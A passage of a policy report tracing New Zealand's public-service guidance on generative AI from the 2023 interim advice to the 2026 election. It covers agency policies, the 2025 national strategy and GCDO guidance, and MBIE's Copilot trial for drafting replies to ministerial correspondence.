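### Blocking tools without banning them

The system leaders wanted agencies to try GenAI cautiously and learn about it, and said they were not suggesting "an interim ban, or a halt on using GenAI". But they also recommended that each agency block GenAI tools on its network until it had applied the guidance.

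These positions are compatible if the block is temporary. An agency would block the tools, write a policy, complete a PIA and then allow approved trials. The one-page summary supports this reading because it places the advice to block beside the warning about shadow IT. The aim was apparently to stop staff from using the tools before the agency had decided on its rules. MBIE had done much the same in March, four months before the guidance came out.

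The system leaders never explained when an agency had "applied" the guidance. They set no deadline and asked nobody to confirm that the work was complete. Some steps, such as monitoring output for bias, have no natural end. An agency that lacked the time or interest to write a policy could leave its block in place indefinitely and still say it was following the advice. A network block also cannot stop an employee from using ChatGPT on a personal phone, so a long block could encourage the unsanctioned use it was meant to prevent.

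The rules were also burdensome for the small uses that the document encouraged. Before a human resources adviser used generative AI to check the wording of a job advertisement, the agency was supposed to complete a PIA and get senior approval. A single assessment covering many similar tasks would have been more practical, but the guidance did not mention this option.

The advice to send policies and PIAs to the GCPO had a related weakness, because it was a request with no deadline or penalty. The GCPO wanted the PIAs to identify agencies that needed support, and did not have to approve them. If an agency sent nothing, the GCPO could not tell whether the agency had no GenAI projects, had skipped the assessment or had not shared it. This made the documents a poor basis for the overall picture of AI use that Hughes wanted James to develop.

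### The September revision

The system leaders revised the guidance on 11 September, according to the web version, New Zealand Government's *Managing the risks of GenAI to the public service* (2023). The main change was that the warning about open-source AI now applied to "publicly available" AI. The revised PDF, New Zealand Government's *Initial advice on Generative Artificial Intelligence in the public service* (2023), still has July 2023 on its cover and does not explain the change.

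The July text warned that developer communities of varying experience could produce open-source software, so agencies could not be sure of its quality or security. It also mentioned uncertain support and possible intellectual property violations. In September the system leaders kept most of these points but presented community-built software as one example of a wider problem with publicly available tools. They defined these as third-party products outside an agency's environment. Such tools had not necessarily passed a risk assessment to the government's standard, or were not covered by a contract made through its procurement process.

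The most likely explanation for the new wording is criticism from the IT industry. Two days after the release, ITP's commentator praised most of the guidance but objected to the GCDO's "anti Open Source position". The commentator argued that the government had committed itself to open source under an international charter, and asked why there was no matching warning about proprietary AI, whose workings customers cannot inspect. The commentator also suspected that the warning had been written with ChatGPT in mind, which is not open source. The new wording fits that suspicion, but no official statement confirms that the article or any other complaint led to the change.

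The complaint about proprietary AI was only partly fair. The July text had no separate point on it, but the procurement advice said that AI systems were often proprietary and that vendors could be reluctant to make them work with other products. The security advice also warned that agencies could see little of what outside providers did with their prompts.

The revision was still an improvement, because whether a tool is open source has little bearing on where a prompt goes. An agency can run an open-source model on its own computers and keep all the text there, while anything an employee types into ChatGPT, which is proprietary, goes to an outside company. The July warning applied to the first case but not the second, although the separate rule on personal information covered both. After September, the warning clearly applied to ChatGPT and similar public tools, the tools public servants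 were most likely to be using without permission.

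## How agencies used the guidance and what replaced it, July 2023 to December 2026

The interim guidance dealt only with the public service. On 24 July 2023, two days before its release, Cabinet told MBIE to develop a broader, cross-agency AI work programme with the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, the Department of Internal Affairs, Stats NZ and others, and to report back to ministers by early 2024. According to the minute in MBIE's *Additional Item* (2023), the programme would cover the public sector, the wider economy and national security. Cabinet did not ask for a national strategy or a new law, and the minute includes no funding.

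Stats NZ's chart of 18 July, *System Map & Work Programme*, listed four pieces of AI work: the GenAI guidance, the report to Cabinet, a meeting with outside experts and industry on 16 August, and the work programme. Of these, only the guidance gave agencies any practical direction that year. The chart also outlined an interim Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, much like the unfunded centre in the 2022 action plan. The centre eventually opened, and by July 2025 it had published guidance on the use of Māori data.

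### The 2024 Cabinet decision

A National-led coalition took office in November 2023 and inherited the deadline. In June 2024 the Cabinet Economic Policy Committee made much the same request as the previous Cabinet. Agencies were to contribute to an integrated work programme by the end of August, and Judith Collins, then Minister of Science, Innovation and Technology, was to bring the programme back by September.

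MBIE's *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows that the committee settled the direction of policy. New Zealand would regulate AI where necessary in a "proportionate and risk-based" way, and would prefer existing mechanisms to a standalone AI Act. It would promote the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, which cover areas including human rights, transparency and accountability. The committee noted that the Privacy Commissioner had concerns, but the minute does not describe them.

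Ministers also agreed to encourage government agencies to adopt AI for its benefits while managing the risks. The interim guidance still applied, including its advice to block GenAI tools until an agency had worked through the rules. The two positions did not strictly conflict, but an agency that had kept its block in place for a year was now at odds with Cabinet's position.

### The national strategy of July 2025

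MBIE published *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence: Investing with Confidence* on 8 July 2025, with a foreword by Shane Reti, who had taken over the science and technology portfolio. The strategy is mainly about getting businesses to use AI. Building the large general-purpose models behind tools like ChatGPT often costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so the government wanted New Zealand firms to become skilled at using models built by others.

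MBIE identified four barriers: uncertainty about regulation, worries about complexity and risk, poor understanding of the benefits, and a lack of skills. In a 2024 survey, 68% of small and medium businesses had no plans to evaluate or invest in AI, compared with 38% in Australia. The government responded to the uncertainty about regulation with a "light-touch and principles-based approach" under existing privacy, consumer and human rights law. MBIE published voluntary guidance for businesses to address worries about complexity and risk. The action listed for improving understanding of the benefits was publishing the strategy itself.

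In the Cabinet paper behind the strategy, Reti told colleagues that the strategy was meant as a signal to investors and other countries, and that having one often counts in international rankings of AI readiness. New Zealand ranked 40th of 188 countries in one index and 35th of 36 in another. He described the business guidance as "as practically important as the strategy is symbolically important", according to MBIE. The strategy needed no new law, and agencies would pay for the work from existing budgets or separate funding.

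Business leaders welcomed the strategy. Simon Bridges, chief executive of the Auckland Business Chamber, said it would give "clarity and confidence" to smaller firms that did not know where to start, according to RNZ's *Government unveils its first-ever national artificial intelligence strategy* (2025). Richard Wagstaff, president of the Council of Trade Unions, objected that a light-touch approach would do nothing for clerical workers at risk of losing their jobs, or for staff whose employers used AI to monitor them.

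The most detailed criticism came from Andrew Lensen, a senior lecturer in AI at Victoria University of Wellington who co-directs an AI consultancy. He told RNZ that the strategy was "worryingly light" on ethical and social issues and that New Zealand needed clear legislation with well-resourced enforcement. His article *New AI strategy is long on 'economic opportunity'* argued that there were few regulatory barriers to remove, and that the business guidance had useful advice on bias and human oversight but companies could ignore it. He preferred the European Union's approach, which bans a few uses of AI, puts strict duties on high-risk ones such as employment decisions, and places few requirements on the rest.

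Lensen also pointed out that the strategy does not mention Te Tiriti o Waitangi, although it does include a case study on Māori data and cultural intellectual property. In the 2023 interim guidance, by contrast, the system leaders strongly recommended working with Māori partners. Collin Bjork, a senior lecturer in communication at Massey University, doubted the economic case too. In *NZ's first national AI strategy released*, he told the Science Media Centre that the expected benefits were "almost certainly overblown".

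Webster took a position between the government's and Lensen's. In a comment his office asked MBIE to include in the Cabinet paper, he supported the ambition and agreed that New Zealand did not need a specific AI law at that stage. But he had yet to see any analysis of where existing rules worked and where they left gaps, and he suggested updating the Privacy Act as an achievable first step. His point about the analysis is hard for the government to answer, because relying on existing law works only if that law is adequate. In the international survey he cited, four out of five New Zealanders thought current regulation of AI was inadequate.

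The strategy changed very little for the public service. It left government use of AI to Collins, by then Minister for Digitising Government, whose officials had already replaced the interim guidance.

### How agencies used the interim guidance

The system leaders had asked agencies to send their GenAI policies to the GCPO. In early February 2024, someone used the OIA to ask which agencies had done so and which had started drafting one. The GCPO's office planned to name Land Information New Zealand, the government's mapping and property records agency, in answer to both questions. The office had received that agency's policy in January, according to emails released by Land Information New Zealand (2024).

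The emails do not show whether the final answer named any other agency. Even if it named only one, others could have had policies, since sharing them was voluntary. Inland Revenue, for example, had drafted a GenAI policy by November 2023.

That detail comes from an internal memo of 22 November 2023 in the Ministry of Social Development's *Official Information Act request* (2024). Staff at the ministry, which pays benefits, had begun asking to use GenAI for tasks such as drafting memos. Ministry officials asked six other agencies and the GCPO what they were doing, and found no standard position and no widespread use. Every agency was still developing its position or had only recently approved it, and a few allowed no use for the time being.

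ACC, the state accident insurer, had gone furthest, buying licences for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, before doing a risk assessment. Its chief executive approved a pilot while staff were still finishing the assessment. The system leaders had advised agencies to do a privacy impact assessment before any testing.

The Ministry of Social Development was more careful. Its officials recommended allowing two low-risk uses without individual approval: using GenAI privately with no ministry information, and using it at work to generate ideas. Every other use would need senior approval case by case. The officials read the Privacy Commissioner's expectations as requiring approval for each tool, but chose to approve each use because one use of ChatGPT can be much riskier than another.

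The memo also suggests why agencies responded so differently to the guidance. After talking to the Department of Internal Affairs, the officials concluded that the guidance was worded cautiously because it was meant for a broad audience, including agencies with less experience and capability. They took its main message to be caution and saw no other particular position in it. A large ministry with its own information policies could therefore treat several of the rules as a starting point.

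The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet built its own tool, Paerata, on a Microsoft model. The department's undated policy, shared with the National Emergency Management Agency, cites the interim guidance and follows much of it. Staff could not use other GenAI tools on work devices, and could enter personal information, even their own, only if it was already public. They had to disclose AI assistance in formal work and could not use Paerata for ministers' speeches.

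However, DPMC departed from one of the system leaders' strongest recommendations. The interim guidance ruled out material classified SENSITIVE or above, but DPMC allowed material up to RESTRICTED, a national security level at least as high as SENSITIVE. The department's reason was that Paerata kept prompts separate and did not train on them. That reasoning is sensible, but it shows that even an agency at the centre of government felt free to replace a main rule with its own judgement.

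A government survey in 2024 found that 37 of 50 organisations were using AI, with 108 use cases between them. The figures don't show how many of those organisations had first written a policy or completed a privacy impact assessment, as the interim guidance asked.

### What the 2025 guidance changed

The Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO) replaced the interim guidance in two steps. The Public Service AI Framework of January 2025 set out the OECD principles and a general direction for all AI work in the public service. Detailed GenAI guidance followed in February. The GCDO says it updates and expands the 2023 text, and lawyers at Bell Gully summarised its main points (Keats and Maharaj (2025), in *Government releases guidance for the responsible use and adoption of Generative AI*). The table compares the two.

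| Subject | Interim guidance, 2023 | GenAI guidance, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified information | Do not use GenAI for anything SENSITIVE or above | Do not enter sensitive or classified information into public tools | Covers more information but fewer tools |
| Personal information | Keep it out of outside tools and avoid it in internal ones; do a PIA before testing | Do a PIA for any new system and design privacy protections in from the start | PIA kept, with more weight on design |
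| Public-facing services | Avoid GenAI | Chatbots that help the public find answers are among the suggested uses | Loosened |
| Official information | Avoid entering anything the agency would withhold | Help with OIA requests is among the suggested uses | Loosened |
| Access to tools | Block them until the agency has applied the guidance | Certify and accredit each system before staff use it | A clearer test of readiness |
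| Approval | Senior approval for GenAI decisions and PIAs | A responsible senior official, with more oversight for higher-risk uses | More proportionate |
| Human oversight | A person checks output and decides what to do with it | People stay involved throughout, especially in decisions | Kept |
| Openness | Tell the public what the agency uses GenAI for | Publish an up-to-date register of uses | Strengthened |
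| Māori data | Work with iwi and other Māori partners | Involve iwi in managing and developing GenAI, and support Māori-led approaches | Kept |
| Accessibility | No separate rule | Include disabled people from design to deployment | Added |

The biggest change was that the GCDO now encouraged agencies to use generative AI for chatbots, automatic notes of service-centre calls and faster answers to information requests. ITP had predicted that the rule on public-facing and business-critical uses would become outdated, and the prediction came true after about 18 months.

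The advice on official information has changed just as much. A tool that helps answer an OIA request has to process the documents, including the parts the agency may withhold, and the system leaders had advised against entering those parts. In October 2026 the Chief Ombudsman, John Allen, whose office investigates complaints about OIA decisions, said that AI could help agencies draft responses and propose redactions, provided people stayed accountable for the decision (Office of the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman's office releases new guidance on official information* (2026)). Central government agencies completed more than 87,000 requests in the last financial year, and Allen said that requesters' own use of AI was adding to the pressure.

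The GCDO also separated two questions that the 2023 guidance had conflated, whether a model is open or proprietary and whether a system is public or enterprise. Anyone can use a public system, but users cannot control its data, whereas one organisation manages an enterprise system. Most of the concerns about prompts depend on whether the system is public or enterprise. This distinction is clearer than the old references to an agency's "environment", but it still fits some products awkwardly. The GCDO describes enterprise systems as "created and used within a specific organisation", while Copilot is a commercial product that Microsoft created and agencies configure.

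Like the interim guidance, the new text left each agency responsible for its own use of GenAI. The GCDO promised more help, including an assurance model for assessing AI systems, a toolkit and an expert advisory panel. Agencies could now match oversight to risk, and so apply less of it to a low-risk task such as checking the wording of a job advertisement, which the 2023 guidance had not clearly allowed.

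### MBIE drops its AI policy

MBIE blocked ChatGPT in 2023. Around May 2025, it gave its staff Copilot, with internal guidance that drew on the GCDO's (MBIE). The Public Service Association (PSA), the main public sector union, says it had a day's notice.

At about the same time, a new internal AI Council told the ministry to write a policy on responsible use. Pennington (2026) describes what happened next in *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended*, an RNZ story from 4 December based on documents that MBIE released under the OIA. A working group from six units, including legal, ethics and privacy, prepared a draft. MBIE consulted on it from December 2025 to late January 2026 and received almost 90 submissions from staff and the union. Submitters raised concerns about risk assessment, approvals, training and a lack of consideration of Māori data sovereignty and Te Tiriti.

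In March 2026 MBIE stopped work on the policy without telling its staff. It stopped because it wanted to "normalise" AI and manage it through its existing oversight of technology. This approach had some merit. GenAI was by then part of ordinary office software, as the Ministry of Social Development had expected in 2023, and a separate policy for it could become as awkward as one for spreadsheets. MBIE also still had its 2025 staff guidance.

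Existing technology oversight can deal with the submitters' concerns about security and who gets access to a tool. It is less clear how it would address their concerns about whether a use of Māori data is appropriate, or whether an analyst has had enough training to notice a false statement. Fleur Fitzsimons, the PSA's national secretary, said the union had heard nothing since it commented on the draft in January.

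### The ministerial letters trial

That month, MBIE tested Copilot on replies to people who write to ministers. Their letters normally include their names and often a personal story, so the 2023 advice to avoid personal information even in internal tools would have been a serious obstacle.

The ministry ran the project with Victoria University of Wellington. According to Templer and Jackson's *Assessing the use of CoPilot to enhance Ministerial processes*, researchers first tried three ways of prompting Copilot on 30 cases and chose the best. Seven people then used it to draft replies to simple, moderate and difficult letters. Only four of them had supporting material, such as earlier replies and policy documents. Experts and managers scored each draft out of 30 for accuracy, tone, completeness and other qualities.

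With background documents, the drafts scored an average of about 28 for simple letters, 27 for moderate ones and 24 for difficult ones. Without them, the averages were 18, 24 and 23. The documents therefore seem to have helped most with simple letters, where a reply often repeats what the minister has already said. Seven people are too few to be sure of this, and one of the four with background documents had no score for the difficult letter. The project team reported that drafting was four to ten times faster, but called this figure anecdotal.

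Copilot also invented content during the trial. Pennington reports that the assessment listed this among the main quality risks, along with replies that strayed outside the minister's portfolio, the wrong tone and unfilled placeholders. Most staff accepted the first draft or made only minor edits. The assessors said this increased the risk of errors, but thought that MBIE's "current robust human review step" kept that risk low.

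This reassurance is hard to accept, because Pennington says the light editing happened during review. A more senior person may have checked the letters again before they went out. The scores do not show how many invented statements the drafts contained or how many a reviewer removed. The Privacy Commissioner warned in 2023 that human review may not be enough, yet every version of the government's guidance has relied on it as a main safeguard.

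The project team recommended a compulsory sign-off with a checklist for facts, policy, tone and portfolio. New staff would work without AI for six months so that they learned the job first. The team also advised MBIE to develop a "governance and transparency framework" and to tell the public when it used Copilot. The proposed framework overlaps with the policy MBIE had just abandoned.

Under other, more ambitious recommendations, MBIE would extend AI to "all common processes" and move towards AI agents within one to two years. Agents can carry out several steps with less direction. An agent would sort the letters by difficulty, find the relevant policy and write a first draft for a person to review. It might later help with briefings and drafts of Cabinet papers.

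MBIE told RNZ in December that the recommendations were not its own and did not say whether it had accepted them. In an undated presentation, Jackson and Templer, MBIE's subject matter lead for ministerial correspondence, say the ministry is extending Copilot-assisted drafting to other portfolios. They say it is also working with the Government Digital Delivery Agency on an agent-based system, with testing due to start in November 2026.

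Fitzsimons said that MBIE had not told the PSA about the trial or involved it in any plan to extend AI to policy advice. More broadly, she objected that the trial had worked only with trained staff and careful human checking, while the government was cutting the experienced people who could do that checking. In May 2026 the Finance Minister, Nicola Willis, had announced the loss of 8,700 public sector jobs. RNZ's *How to cut public sector jobs?* (2026) reported that officials' papers tied the cuts to much greater use of AI. Her objection is fair for letters that need policy knowledge, because a reviewer without that knowledge cannot easily spot a claim that is plausible but made up.

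### The 2026 election

AI regulation became an election issue in 2026. In August, Lensen told The Spinoff that New Zealand "continues to fall behind on regulation" and risked looking out of touch to its trading partners (*If AI is about to upend everything, where's all the AI policy?*). In September, the opposition Labour Party promised an Office of AI, with a senior minister accountable for its work, and clear standards to keep people accountable for decisions that affect lives. It accused National of pushing AI across the public service while cutting jobs, without being open about human oversight or long-term costs (*Making AI work for NZ*, 2026). RNZ's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026) reported that Labour also promised the public service "clear expectations".

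The final election results on 27 November left the governing coalition short of a majority, and Christopher Luxon needed the support of the centrist Opportunity Party to remain prime minister (Reuters, *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count*, 2026). Oliver reported on 30 November, in *Kingmaker or spoiler?* (2026), that Luxon was staying on as caretaker while the parties negotiated and that a new government was unlikely before the new year. AI policy appears not to have changed since the vote, so the 2025 strategy and the GCDO's guidance still applied in early December.
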